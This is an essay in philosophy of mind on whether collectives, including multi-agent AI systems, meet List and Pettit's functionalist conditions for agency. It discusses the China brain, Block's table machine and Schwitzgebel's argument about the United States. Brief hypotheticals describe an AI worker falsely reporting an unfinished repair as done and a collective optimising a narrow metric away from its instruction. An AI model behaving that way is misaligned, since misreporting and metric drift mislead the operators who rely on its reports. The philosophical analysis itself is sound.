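# When a collective is an agent: the functionalist conditions of representation, motivation and processing, and how AI collectives meet them

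## The three conditions and the systems they are applied to

A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, with beliefs and goals that explain what it does. The usual examples are organisations of people, such as firms, collegial courts, universities, churches, NGOs and whole states (List 2021, *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*). People say that a company wants a bigger share of the market, or that a government believes its neighbour is arming. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that, for some collectives, such statements are more than shorthand for what the directors want or the ministers believe. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) sets out what a collective needs in order to be an agent in its own right.

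The same question arises for AI collectives, which consist of several AI systems, or several running copies of one model, that work together and exchange information. The parts may be agents, but whether the whole is also an agent is a separate question. According to List, computer scientists have written a great deal about systems of many agents, but mostly about how the agents interact and less about whether agency emerges in the system as a whole. List and Pettit's definition of an agent suits this question because it is not specific to people, and the motivating example in their book is a robot.

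### What the definition asks for

An intentional agent, in List's restatement, is an entity within some environment that meets at least three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are. These are its beliefs, in the widest sense of the word.
- It has motivational states, which encode how things are to be. These are its desires or goals.
- It has a capacity to process these states and act on them, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

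List gives the example of a person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The desire gives the person a reason to look for tea, and the belief gives them a reason to look in the kitchen rather than the cellar.

List (2021) words the third condition as a capacity to interact with the environment on the basis of the two kinds of state. The 2011 definition, which Champagne (2014) reports in a critical review of the book, also mentions processing the states. A system that could act on its beliefs but never revise them would meet the 2021 wording, at least if read literally, but not the 2011 definition. List probably intends no change, since he writes later in the same article that both group agents and AI systems must update their beliefs in response to input from the environment. "Processing" therefore covers both revising the states and acting on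 the two kinds together.

Consciousness is not among the conditions, and neither are emotion, language or a brain. Adult human beings have hopes, fears and the ability to reason about what they ought to do, and List treats these as marks of a more sophisticated agent, which a simpler agent can lack. (A collective that is to answer for its conduct, as a person can, needs a good deal more.)

The list of conditions can be this short because of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share hardly any parts, but both are clocks because both keep time. Similarly, the belief that it is raining is whatever state arises when there are signs of rain, goes away when the signs do, and leads a creature that wants to stay dry to look for shelter. Neurons can do that job, and if something else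 can too, then a system made of it can have the belief. List therefore describes agency as running on different hardware, which is biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in group agents. He even describes group agents as AI systems with social hardware. He expects new technology to blur the boundaries between these kinds. An AI collective already combines two of them, since its parts are electronic but are joined by social arrangements such as a division of labour, reports and a common record.

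The book defines a state as representational if it plays the role of depicting the world and motivational if it plays the role of motivating action. Champagne finds this "not really helpful", and he has a point, because the definitions come close to repeating the words they explain. Philosophers' idea of direction of fit explains the difference better. A belief has to change when it doesn't match the world, whereas an agent tries to change the world to match its goals.

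Suppose a warehouse keeps a stock record and a target on separate sheets, and each reads "forty boxes". A clerk counts only thirty boxes, so the clerk changes the stock record to thirty, leaves the target as it is, and orders ten more boxes. The stock record is the warehouse's belief and the target is its goal, but because the words on the two sheets were the same, we can tell which is which only by seeing what the warehouse does when the count doesn't match them.

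For List, agency consists in meeting the three conditions. Some philosophers hold that an agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain and predict by treating it as one, but List takes that kind of success only as good evidence of agency. Champagne had read the 2011 book as a theory on which the question of whether groups truly have representational and motivational states can be postponed, so long as it is useful to talk as if they did. List's later reading commits him to more, because it allows that a collective could look like an agent from outside without being one.

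### The robot on the table

The only job of the robot in the 2011 book is to set objects upright on a flat surface. According to *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023), it would need receptors that continually scan the table and register whether each glass, cup or bottle is standing or lying on its side. It would also need wheels to move, something to grasp with and levers to lift. And it would need an organisation that connects the receptors to these moving parts, so that when a bottle is on its side, the robot makes the right movements for the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

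The robot's receptors produce its beliefs, or representational states. Each is a change inside the robot that a fallen bottle causes and that then guides what the robot does. Pettit allows this change to be of almost any kind. The wheels, grasping mechanism and levers serve the third condition, along with whatever corrects the robot's movement as it happens. There may be no separate part that is the motivational state. The goal lies in how the whole robot tends to behave. It acts when a bottle is on its side, and keeps acting until every bottle is upright. A designer could write the goal into a line of code, but the line would count as a goal only because the robot behaved this way.

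Such a robot will make mistakes. Odd lighting may mislead it about where a bottle is, which Pettit classes as an epistemic failure, or it may knock a glass off the edge of the table, which he classes as a practical one. Neither failure disqualifies it as an agent, because Pettit requires it to be reliable only in normal circumstances. Independent criteria must determine which circumstances are normal, presumably so that nobody can excuse every failure by calling the circumstances abnormal.

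A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, so it would be an agent if pursuing a purpose were enough, which Pettit finds implausible. The robot also has just one purpose, but Pettit distinguishes it from the sunflower by the range of circumstances it handles. The sunflower copes with changes in the angle of the sun, while the robot has to vary its behaviour from bottle to bottle. He calls this ability to adapt to varied circumstances purposive flexibility. The variation must be more significant, "intuitively", than what the sunflower faces, so the boundary is a matter of judgement and some machines will be borderline.

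Still, the three conditions are easy to meet, since even a machine that picks up bottles meets them. Champagne objects that List and Pettit model group agents on educated adults and pass over infants and animals. His objection applies less to these conditions than to the book's later chapters, where, by his account, a group has to track the truth to function well.

### Standards of rationality

A system can have beliefs and goals and still be irrational. In 2007, Pettit set out three standards of rationality for an agent. According to Champagne, Pettit's book with List has much the same standards, but with the word "fact" in place of "evidence".

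*Attitude to evidence* concerns whether the system's beliefs fit its evidence. The robot should come to believe that a bottle has fallen when its receptors show one on its side, and should drop the belief once the bottle is standing. *Attitude to attitude* concerns how well the beliefs and goals fit with each other. The robot has too few of them for much conflict, but a company can adopt a sales plan that relies on a delivery in March and a factory plan that schedules it for May. *Attitude to action* concerns whether the system acts as its beliefs and goals require. A company fails here if it wants to stop a leak, believes that a certain valve is open, and has someone standing next to that valve, but leaves it open. It fails even if all its beliefs are true and consistent.

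An agent can meet these standards more or less well. The book requires "a modicum of rationality", a phrase quoted by Champagne, and treats a group as more rational the more matches it achieves between fact, attitude and action. On this account, a group that also develops a way to notice and reduce its own mismatches is reasoning. A committee reasons in this sense when its members see that two of its decisions conflict and vote again.

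Consistency is a more pressing problem for collectives than for single animals. An animal gets much of it from having one nervous system, whereas the members of a collective can easily contradict one another. List is clear that disagreement among members does not in itself rule out collective agency. A party's members may disagree about its direction for years, and the party can remain an agent as long as nobody can explain its overall behaviour without treating it as one. The problem arises when the party's own attitudes contradict one another.

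### Two kinds of robustness

A system might show the right pattern of belief, goal and action once, by luck. Pettit therefore adds two robustness requirements, one internal and one situational.

Internal robustness means that the pattern survives changes in what physically carries the states. When the parts are people, the obvious change is turnover. A company's policy of checking every valve twice should outlast the engineer who introduced it, and it should not matter whether the policy is written in a manual or kept up by the night shift out of habit. Pettit (2023) makes a similar demand when he writes that a corporation has a basis for updating its attitudes that holds "over changes in or of its personnel".

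AI systems go through different changes. An operator may restart a component, swap one copy of a model for another, replace the model with a newer one, or move the stored records to a different database. Some of these are more severe tests than others. Two copies of a model share everything it learned in training, so swapping them is a much smaller change than a company losing an employee. The collective can lose only the information that was stored nowhere except in the old copy's working context, the text it was processing at the time. Replacing the model with one from a different developer is more like hiring a new person.

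Situational robustness means that the pattern survives changes in circumstances. It is purposive flexibility applied to a group. When a supplier fails or a law changes, a company should change what it does so that it can keep pursuing its aims. Pettit requires this only for changes that the group's organisation can cope with, and he allows that a group that dissolves before such a change occurs may still have had the capacity. For an AI collective, the changes might be a sudden rise in demand, a tool that stops working, or a kind of fault that the instructions don't describe.

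Capable parts, human or artificial, complicate this demand. A clever employee or a general-purpose language model can improvise in a situation for which the group has no procedure, and then the flexibility belongs to the part. We can credit the collective with flexibility only if we find it in how the parts are arranged.

### Collections, joint actions and group agents

Most sets of people are not agents. List's example of a mere collection is the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. Each has somewhere to go, and ascribing a goal to all of them together explains nothing further about their movements.

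Joint action is harder to distinguish from group agency, because people who act jointly may share an aim, as when workers strike or villagers provide a public good such as a well. In List's view, the individuals remain the agents in these cases, even if they share intentions and all benefit. Organised collectives often rely on joint action, so it may be an ingredient of group agency, but it is not sufficient.

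Pettit's case of some people on a beach shows why. A child is in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone, but everybody sees that a human chain would work and that enough others would join in, so they form one and save the child. Pettit then supposes that a life raft had been lying on the sand, or that the same people had been out hiking and had found the child at the edge of a crumbling cliff. Nothing about the group as such determines what it would have done in those cases. One can only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have hit on. A corporation, a church or a club is different because it has what Pettit describes as a plan for making plans, an established procedure for working out what to do across a range of circumstances.

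Champagne suspects that List and Pettit drew the line where they did so that commercial corporations would count as agents and ethnic groups would not. He observes that people also talk about what generation X values, and that the account does nothing to explain such talk. The beach case partly answers him, because one can check whether a group has a procedure for new circumstances without first deciding which groups one wants to count as agents.

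Pettit's account of what members must contribute to a group agent is about people, and it needs adjustment to apply to AI. In 2023 he describes group agency as something that human beings exercise together, and he requires members to go along with the group intentionally, if only in the weak sense that they foresee that they are contributing to what it does. They may do so unwillingly, for lack of another job. The requirement in the 2011 book seems to have been weaker. Champagne quotes it as allowing individuals to contribute to a group agent without being aware that it exists, which he finds unacceptable. An AI worker that sees only its own assignment would qualify as a member under the 2011 wording but perhaps not under the 2023 one.

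This need not settle whether the whole is an agent. Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as agents, although he thinks their members follow a more or less mechanical program over which they have no discretion. An AI collective could therefore qualify under the same three conditions whether its parts can knowingly go along with it, as in a company, or cannot, as in a hive.

### A planner, three workers and a shared memory

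A common design for an AI collective has a planner, several workers and a shared memory that they all read and write. For example, an operator might tell a collective with three workers to keep a web service responding within 200 milliseconds. The planner divides the task, assigns the parts and decides what happens next. The first worker measures the response time, the second searches the logs (the servers' running record of their activity) for causes of delay, and the third changes the settings of the servers and the database. Each reports back when it has finished. The shared memory holds the operator's instruction, the latest measurements and a list of the changes so far. When the response time rises to 350 milliseconds, the first worker writes the figure into the memory. The planner reads it and asks for a cause, and the second worker reports that one database query has become slow. The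 planner then has the third worker add an index, a kind of lookup table that speeds up such queries, and the first worker measures the response time again.

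## What ordinary speech and social science show

The operator might well say that this collective wants to reduce the response time, or that it thinks the database is at fault. List argues that such talk can be more than shorthand, starting from how social scientists explain what firms and states do.

### The argument from indispensability

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
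- Premise 2: If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that the entity really has the property.
- Conclusion: We have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

In support of Premise 1, List points to the theory of the firm in economics, which models a firm as a rational actor, and to theories of international relations that do the same for states. Scholars often model the Cold War, for example, as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economic model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. The argument covers only collectives that we cannot explain without treating them as agents, so it does not apply to the pedestrians on a street.

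Premise 2 comes from a wider principle about what exists, the "naturalistic ontological attitude". On this principle, we find out which things and properties are real by checking which ones are indispensable to our best scientific theories. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain what they observe, which gives us reason to think both are real. This reason is provisional because scientists may revise the theory, or we may have special grounds to doubt it.

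But scientists also rely on descriptions that they know to be false. Engineers treat water as a continuous substance when they calculate how it flows through a pipe, because they could hardly do the calculation molecule by molecule, but they know that water is made of molecules. List could answer that this knowledge gives us a special reason to doubt the description. We also know that a firm consists of people, but for a functionalist this doesn't count against the firm having beliefs, just as being made of neurons doesn't count against a person having them. Someone who rejects functionalism will find this answer much less convincing. So the usefulness of group minds to science is evidence that they are real only for people who already accept that a group is the sort of thing that could have a mind.

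Premise 1 also requires more than convenience. An economist may treat a firm as a single maximiser to keep the mathematics manageable, while believing that the incentives of managers and workers would explain more. The firm's agency is then a simplification the economist could drop.

### Why successful interpretation is only evidence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not separate usefulness from reality in this way. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" by this method. People and complex animals qualify, but volcanoes and the solar system do not, because we can predict them better from physical laws and causes.

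List treats such success as only a sign that something meets the three conditions. The sign can appear even when the conditions aren't met, just as a thermometer held against a lamp can give a high reading when there is no fever.

The difference matters for machines because we can inspect how they work. Suppose a web service recovers from every slowdown during a quiet week, and its users conclude that something is watching over it. An engineer then finds a timer that restarts the servers every hour. On List's view, this discovery shows that the users were wrong, whereas on Dennett's view they would be wrong only in predictions that failed later, when a restart couldn't fix a slowdown.

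In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues that the intentional stance does not work well on groups. He is responding to the 2011 book, which he reads as following Dennett, and he objects that members of a group often have reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a committee of three will replace a pump only if a majority finds that the pump is worn and a majority finds that the budget allows a new one. Anna believes both things. Ben believes that the pump is worn but that there is no money, and Carla believes that there is money but that the pump is sound. If they vote honestly, both questions pass and the committee buys the pump. To prevent the purchase, Ben votes that the pump is sound. The committee now holds that the pump is sound, although two of its three members believe that it is worn.

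An observer who knew what Ben wanted would have predicted this outcome, but one who treated the committee as an agent responding to its evidence would have predicted the opposite. Moen concludes that treating a group as an agent is a reliable way to predict its behavior only under ideal circumstances.

One false belief doesn't disqualify an agent, since even the robot on the table makes mistakes in bad light. Ben's vote is more troubling because it comes from the ordinary working of the committee. How far it undermines Premise 1 depends on how often members have both a motive and an opportunity to misreport, which varies by group.

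### Whether speakers mean the group or its members

List also supports realism by appealing to how people ordinarily speak about collectives. That support is weak if speakers only ever mean the members. "Acme Corp. is in debt" is clearly about the company, because it can be true even if no employee or shareholder is in debt. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, asked whether people also use words such as "believes" and "wants" about the group itself, not just its members.

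In one study, 116 students and faculty at Yale read eight short stories. In one story, some members of a community association love punk and can't stand classical music, others have the opposite taste, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, a large organisation builds a space shuttle, but no single person works on every part of it. Some participants judged whether the group had a certain mental state, some whether any member had it, and some whether each member had it. In stories of this kind, participants agreed much more that the group preferred classic rock, or knew how to build a shuttle, than that any member did. In a different story, the members of an organisation against the death penalty also formed a historical society with the same membership. Participants were readier to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the society did.

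So the statements about the group were not shorthand for statements about any member or each member, though they may still have been about the members taken together. "The organisation knows how to build a shuttle" could mean that its engineers have the knowledge between them. The experiment did not include that option.

People are more willing to say that an individual caused a side effect intentionally when the effect is bad than when it is good. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, looked for the same pattern in judgements about a group. Participants read about a company board that adopts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. On a scale from 0 to 8, their average agreement that the board had intentionally harmed the environment was 7.48, but their average agreement that it had intentionally helped the environment was only 1.29.

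In the next version, every member of the board personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the board adopted it anyway. Of the participants who read that the programme did harm, 76 per cent still judged that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. Michael and Szigeti infer that people ascribe the intention to the board itself. But in a further experiment, with 411 participants and three named board members, participants ascribed a good deal of intention even to members who had opposed the programme (5.08 on average over the harmful and helpful versions, against 5.61 for their board). Many participants therefore seem not to have pictured a board with an intention that its members lacked. Still, judgments about the board differed between the harmful and helpful versions even after Michael and Szigeti controlled for judgments about the members.

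There is a more basic problem with using these answers as evidence about groups. The board has the same organisation, aim and indifference in the harmful and helpful versions, yet the ratings are six points apart because the effect on the environment differs. People judge individuals with the same bias, so it doesn't count against groups in particular, but it suggests that such ratings are a poor way to find out what states a group has. Michael and Szigeti accept that ordinary people may be wrong, but they claim that anyone who denies group agency must explain why so many people make the mistake.

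Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally understand such statements as ascribing mental states to various members, not to the group itself. Both sides may be right about different sentences. Jenkins and colleagues wrote stories in which the group's mental states differed from its members'. In everyday talk the two rarely differ, so a listener seldom has to decide whether a statement is about the group or its members.

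The dispute began over whether people attribute feelings to groups. *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, discusses a 2008 experiment in which Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked participants to rate sentences about a company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.6, while "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" averaged 2.7. When Sytsma and Machery repeated the test with 51 students, the averages were 6.5 and 1.6. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people don't attribute conscious experience to groups because of their physical makeup. Sytsma and Machery object that companies also behave unlike people. Their students gave 1.2 to a sentence in which Acme eats a burrito and 6.7 to one in which it builds a factory. People may likewise think a company can't feel joy or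 pain because it can't smile or wince.

The three conditions require the states that people most readily ascribe to companies, and they don't require feelings. But the participants were rating how natural a sentence sounds. "The market is nervous" also sounds natural, though few people who say it believe that the market has a mind.

Brain imaging has the same limitation. Jenkins and colleagues also scanned 19 people while they read that a man named George Hailwood, or a company named United Food Corp., was sure that rutabaga production was falling. The brain regions that people use to think about other minds were about equally active in both cases. *Common brain regions with distinct patterns of neural responses* describes two further experiments in which many of the same regions responded to both groups and individuals, though several responded in distinguishable patterns. Both results concern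 the brain of the person thinking about the group, and they would be the same if the group had no beliefs.

*The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* reports that the more mind people ascribe to a group, the less they ascribe to its members. List and Pettit's theory includes no such trade-off, since a company can meet their three conditions for agency without its employees being any less agents themselves. If people judge AI collectives the same way they judge human groups, an operator who is impressed by each worker's abilities may overlook the agency of the whole, and one who sees the workers as simple tools may be too quick to treat the whole as an agent.

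How an entity is described also affects whether people ascribe feelings to it. Knobe and Prinz's participants gave 5.6 out of 7 when asked whether a chair that a sorceress had endowed with a mind could feel happy or sad, and 1.8 when asked about Acme. Phelan reports in *the analytic functionalists were probably right* that people also ascribe feelings to robots if the description emphasises how the robot functions. Viewers of a simple animation even say that one triangle is chasing another. Because people talk this way so readily, we learn very little about an AI collective from an operator saying "it wants". We need to know whether the operator could explain the collective's behaviour equally well without saying it.

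### Whether "the system wants" explains anything

For a single episode, the operator could drop the claim that "the system wants a fast service" without losing any of the explanation, because the planner's instruction and the workers' reports already explain why the third worker added the index.

The goal becomes more useful over many episodes. Suppose a slow query causes the delay one week, a full disk the next and a faulty update the week after. The messages and repairs differ each time, but the response time always comes back below 200 milliseconds. Someone who knows the goal can predict this without knowing anything about queries or disks. A complete log of messages explains each recovery separately but leaves out what they have in common. So the log's completeness does not make the goal dispensable. If it did, a complete record of someone's neurons would show that the person has no goals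 either.

The comparison with neurons is limited, because nobody thinks that a neuron wants anything, but the planner may well be an agent. "The planner wants a fast service, and the workers do what it assigns" is as short as "the system wants a fast service" and predicts the same recoveries. We can also explain the recoveries by taking Dennett's *design stance*, which means predicting that a thing will do what its maker built it to do. The software passes every reading above 200 milliseconds to a planner whose prompt contains instructions to deal with it. The collective's own agency is indispensable only if it explains something that these two explanations don't.

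Suppose someone replaced the planner halfway through a repair with a model from another developer. If the work continued towards the same target and the new planner avoided the fixes that had already failed, we would need both planners' wants to explain the repair, one after the other, but could explain all of it by the collective's wants. This would be some evidence that the collective has wants. But a sceptic could reply that both planners read the same instruction in the shared memory, just as two night guards might read the same notice on a door.

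A case in which the collective departs from its instructions would be harder to explain away. Suppose that the first worker always measures the response time on the home page, and the third worker keeps whichever changes lower it. After a month the home page is very fast and the other pages have become slow. This outcome was not in any prompt, and no component was aiming at it. We can better predict which changes will be kept next month by supposing that the collective is pursuing a fast home page than by reading the operator's instruction or asking what the planner wants.

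Even here, "wants" may be too strong. A simple selection process that keeps whatever lowers a number could produce the same drift without anything that deserves to be called belief. We would have better reason to speak of a goal if the home page moved to a new address and the collective found it and carried on. If the collective kept measuring an empty page at the old address, it would be enough to describe its behavior as selection.

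Moen's objection applies to AI collectives too, although workers without interests of their own have less reason than Ben to misreport. If a worker reports an unfinished repair as finished, it puts a false statement into the shared memory, and the planner acts on it. We then have to look at that worker to explain what the collective does next.

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit holds that in practice only evidence of how a group deals with others, not of how it deals with its impersonal environment, can establish that it is an agent. If he is right, seeing the collective restore response times for a year would not settle whether it is an agent. The operator would also need to see it make a commitment to someone and keep it.

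## Thought experiments: do the conditions let in too much?

Even if an operator could establish that a collective meets List and Pettit's three conditions, those conditions may be too weak to guarantee that it is an agent. A definition of agency overgenerates when it counts non-agents as agents. Philosophers test for this by describing a system that seems to meet the definition, often one that nobody could build, and asking whether we can believe it is an agent. A defender of the definition who can't believe it has to show that the system fails the conditions, or add another condition.

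### The thermostat

List and Pettit accept the robot that sets bottles upright as an agent. A thermostat is simpler, and so a harder test of the conditions. It registers the room temperature and turns on the heating when this falls below a target. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, concedes that a thermostat might qualify as an agent in a very basic sense, with a belief about the actual temperature, a desire about the target, and the power to act on both. He adds that we gain little by seeing it this way, because there is a more straightforward mechanical explanation.

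An engineer can easily explain what a thermostat does without calling it an agent, but this doesn't show that it isn't one, because List treats the usefulness of calling something an agent only as evidence that it is. If the thermostat's bending metal strip really functions as a belief, it does so however easily the bending can be explained. List can say at most that the argument from indispensability gives us no reason to believe the thermostat is an agent.

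Pettit's requirement of purposive flexibility is a better reason to exclude the thermostat. A thermostat responds to changes in one quantity by switching one thing on or off, which puts it in the same class as the sunflower. It can't distinguish between an open window, a broken boiler and a sensor mounted above a radiator, though each calls for a different response. The standards of rationality also have almost nothing to apply to, because the thermostat has only one belief at a time, so its beliefs can't conflict, and it has no other evidence that could reveal a false reading.

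Engineers could gradually make the thermostat as flexible as the robot, though. They could add a second sensor and a rule for when the two readings differ, then a record of how fast the room usually warms up, then a way to infer from slow warming that the boiler has failed and to request a repair. No single step would look like the one at which the thermostat became an agent. This is a reason to expect borderline cases, which Pettit's appeal to intuition already allowed for, rather than a reason to count the ordinary thermostat as an agent.

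Plenty of software is at the thermostat's end of this series. Suppose an operator keeps a web service fast with a single rule that adds a server whenever the load passes a certain level. The service then works like a thermostat for response times, even if it runs on a thousand machines.

### A mind made out of people

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block accuses functionalism of overgeneration on a larger scale. He calls the fault liberalism, which the lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia* explain as ascribing mental properties to things that lack them.

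Block begins with a crude theory that defines pain as a state that skin damage causes and that makes a person say "ouch" and wrinkle their brow. He says it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that fits this description but feels no pain. A functionalist will reply that real pain has a much more complicated role. Block's next case is meant to defeat that reply by reproducing the functional organisation of a whole person, however complicated.

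In this case, now known as the China brain, the government of China persuades a billion people to take part in an hour-long experiment. Each has a two-way radio that connects them to certain other people and to an artificial body. Satellites display letters, visible throughout the country, that show what state the whole system is in. Each participant has only a simple job, such as pressing a certain button when they see a certain letter and receive a certain signal. Together, they do for the artificial body what a brain does for an ordinary one. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction*, quote Block's claim that the system could be functionally equivalent to you for the hour, and his doubt about whether it would have "qualitative states", which are states that feel a certain way, such as being in pain or seeing red.

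Block's doubt therefore concerns conscious experience. The system meets all three conditions for agency if you do. When a chair is in the way, the pattern of signals changes and the body walks around it. When the system wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen, the body goes to the kitchen. It is strange to say that a billion people with radios collectively want tea, but not absurd in the way it may be to say that they have a headache none of them feels. One can be sure that the system feels nothing and still accept that it has beliefs and goals.

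A critic could reply that nothing really has beliefs unless it is conscious. List considers building consciousness into the definition of agency, but objects that this would not be illuminating and might make the definition less useful to science. He and the critic therefore disagree about what to call an agent before they disagree about any particular group, though his objection doesn't prove the critic wrong about belief.

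The China brain raises a different problem for a theory of *group* agents. The participants and their equipment would be a group agent by definition, since together they qualify as an agent. But that agent hardly belongs to the participants in the way a court belongs to its judges. Judges consider the question that the court will answer, whereas a participant in Block's experiment has no view about whether there is tea in the kitchen and doesn't know that the question has come up.

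Pettit requires members to foresee, at least, that they are contributing to what the group does. Participants who know they are helping to run an artificial body would meet this requirement, but participants who think they are testing radios would not. The signals could be identical in both cases, though, and the body would walk to the kitchen either way. It seems better to say that both cases involve an agent, and that what the participants know determines whether they are its members or only its parts.

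### Answers from a table

In 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that behaves intelligently but, he argued, has no intelligence. He was criticising the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge has a typed conversation with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. In a text used on the course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block treats Turing's proposal as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, meaning one based on behaviour alone.

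Suppose the test lasts an hour. Programmers write out every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. Nobody could build such a machine, because even if the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the programmers would have to write 10^60 conversations. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. It would pass the test, even though the programmers did all the thinking when they chose its lines.

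The machine seems to have beliefs about what the judge has told it, but when it learns a fact, it forms no single state that combines with others to produce the various replies that depend on that fact. Suppose the judge mentions a sister. The machine's later replies are all consistent with the judge having a sister, so one could call its place in the table a belief that she exists. But the programmers wrote each of those replies separately. If someone deleted the line in which the machine asks the sister's name, the joke about sisters ten lines later would still be there.

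So the machine fails the first condition if that condition is about states inside the system. The machine is harder to exclude on Dennett's view, because the prediction that it will talk sensibly holds for the whole hour.

Pettit replies to cases like this that an agent must be enduringly organised within itself. The table in Block's machine is internal and lasts as long as the machine does, so the reply works only if the table isn't organised in the right way. Pettit presumably wouldn't count a list of separate answers as the right kind of organisation, since nothing in the list works out what to do.

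Like this machine, a language model produces replies from text that people wrote earlier, but no model has room for the table. Even a trillion stored numbers would be far too few, so a model that talks sensibly about new matters must compute many of its replies from states that it uses repeatedly. We can test whether any of those states is a belief by changing one fact. Suppose we tell the model that the post office now closes at five instead of six, then ask whether there is time to send a parcel at half past five, when to leave the house, and what the notice on the door should say. If all three answers change to fit, one state probably functions as a belief. If only the last one changes, at least some of the model's answers are closer to entries in a table.

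The word "enduringly" is harder to apply. A model loses what it learned in a conversation when its context ends, unless something stores it. But the China brain also lasts only an hour, and an agent could surely have a short life. Pettit could reasonably mean that the same organisation must explain the system's successes for as long as the agent exists.

### A body run from Mars

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described another deceptive system in his 1983 book *Sense and Content*. A computer on Mars controls a humanlike, brainless body by radio. It receives signals from the body's senses and sends back commands to move. To someone across the street, the body seems to see the traffic, want to reach the other side, and wait for a gap.

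Pettit's reply here depends on the words "within itself". Nothing in the body forms a view of the traffic or decides when to cross, because all of that happens on Mars. The same movements can also be different actions when their causes differ. In Block's example from *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the motions of throwing something could instead be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause. Similarly, if someone on Mars were operating the body for fun and made it wave to a neighbour, that person would be making a joke.

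The body alone is not the agent, but the body and the Martian computer could together be one, even though they are far apart, as long as the computer isn't just looking up answers in a table. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines intelligent sea animals, the supersquids, whose brains are spread through a thousand detachable limbs. The parts communicate by light, so a supersquid can send its limbs far across the sea and still be one animal, thinking with hardly any disruption.

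We can therefore apply Pettit's reply only once we know where a system begins and ends. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, makes having such boundaries a separate condition. He asks what makes a group an individual capable of acting, a requirement that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) called the individuality criterion of agency.

The boundary of an AI collective is easy to draw in the wrong place. Many operators run the coordinating software on their own computers but use language models on another company's servers. If we count only what is on the operator's computers, we have a marionette. If we count everything that regularly helps to produce the collective's responses, the organisation may be inside after all, just as a firm doesn't lose its policies by renting its filing cabinets. It would be different if the operator read every report and typed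 every next instruction. The decisions would then be the operator's, and the rest of the system would be a tool. (A planner that makes every decision raises a similar question from inside the collective.)

Scripted workflows, in which a fixed program calls language models in a fixed order, pass Pettit's test too easily. Suppose an insurer's program sends each claim to one model to summarise, to a second to compare with the policy, and to a third to draft a letter. The script is part of the system and may run unchanged for years, so the system is enduringly organised within itself in the ordinary sense of those words. But if a customer attaches two contradictory policies, the script has no step for asking which one applies, so the third model drafts the letter even if the second model detects the contradiction.

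A programmer could add a branch for this case and another for the next surprise. The more the system relied on such branches, the more it would resemble Block's table, because the programmer would have worked out the responses in advance. The models may be very flexible within their own steps, but to be an agent, the workflow itself must be flexible in choosing and ordering the steps, and neither endurance nor an internal script provides that.

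### Whether the United States is conscious

Schwitzgebel uses the supersquids in an argument about a real collective. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most materialists also accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved very much like us would be conscious whatever their bodies were like. The supersquid example suggests that the parts of such an alien's body needn't be physically connected.

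He then imagines antheads, which look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Antheads appreciate Shakespeare, although no single insect knows anything about him. If they are conscious, a conscious being can be made up of separate animals. It also doesn't have to be clever, if rabbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel concludes that a materialist has no good reason to deny that the United States, understood as an entity made up of its people, is conscious.

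Part of Schwitzgebel's case compares the number of connections in a human brain and in the United States. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and each eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If even one three-hundredth of what people see counts as information from other people, that also gives about 10^14 connections. He accepts that quantity alone isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. So he adds that the country uses its information to pursue goals and monitor itself. Its army moves around a mountain instead of crashing into it, its Census Bureau counts its people, and its State Department announces its foreign policy positions.

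These last examples are good evidence of agency, and few people who believe in group agents would object, since states are among List's standard cases. Schwitzgebel's examples of the United States consuming bananas and expanding west as its population grew are weaker, because even if a government is an agent, not everything its citizens do is an act of that agent. The country has no procedure for deciding how many bananas Americans will eat, and its expansion was partly government policy and partly the separate decisions of settlers.

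Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, leaves it open whether we should accept that the United States is conscious or reject the materialism that leads to this conclusion. His argument does not force a defender of group agency to choose, because List separates two things that we call consciousness. One is awareness, which means having information and being able to use, report and attend to it. In this sense, the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation. A university can be asleep over the vacation, when its email servers send automatic replies, and wake up when there is a scandal. The other is experience, which an entity has if there is something it is like to be that entity. List is confident that group agents can have awareness, but argues that they have little or no experience.

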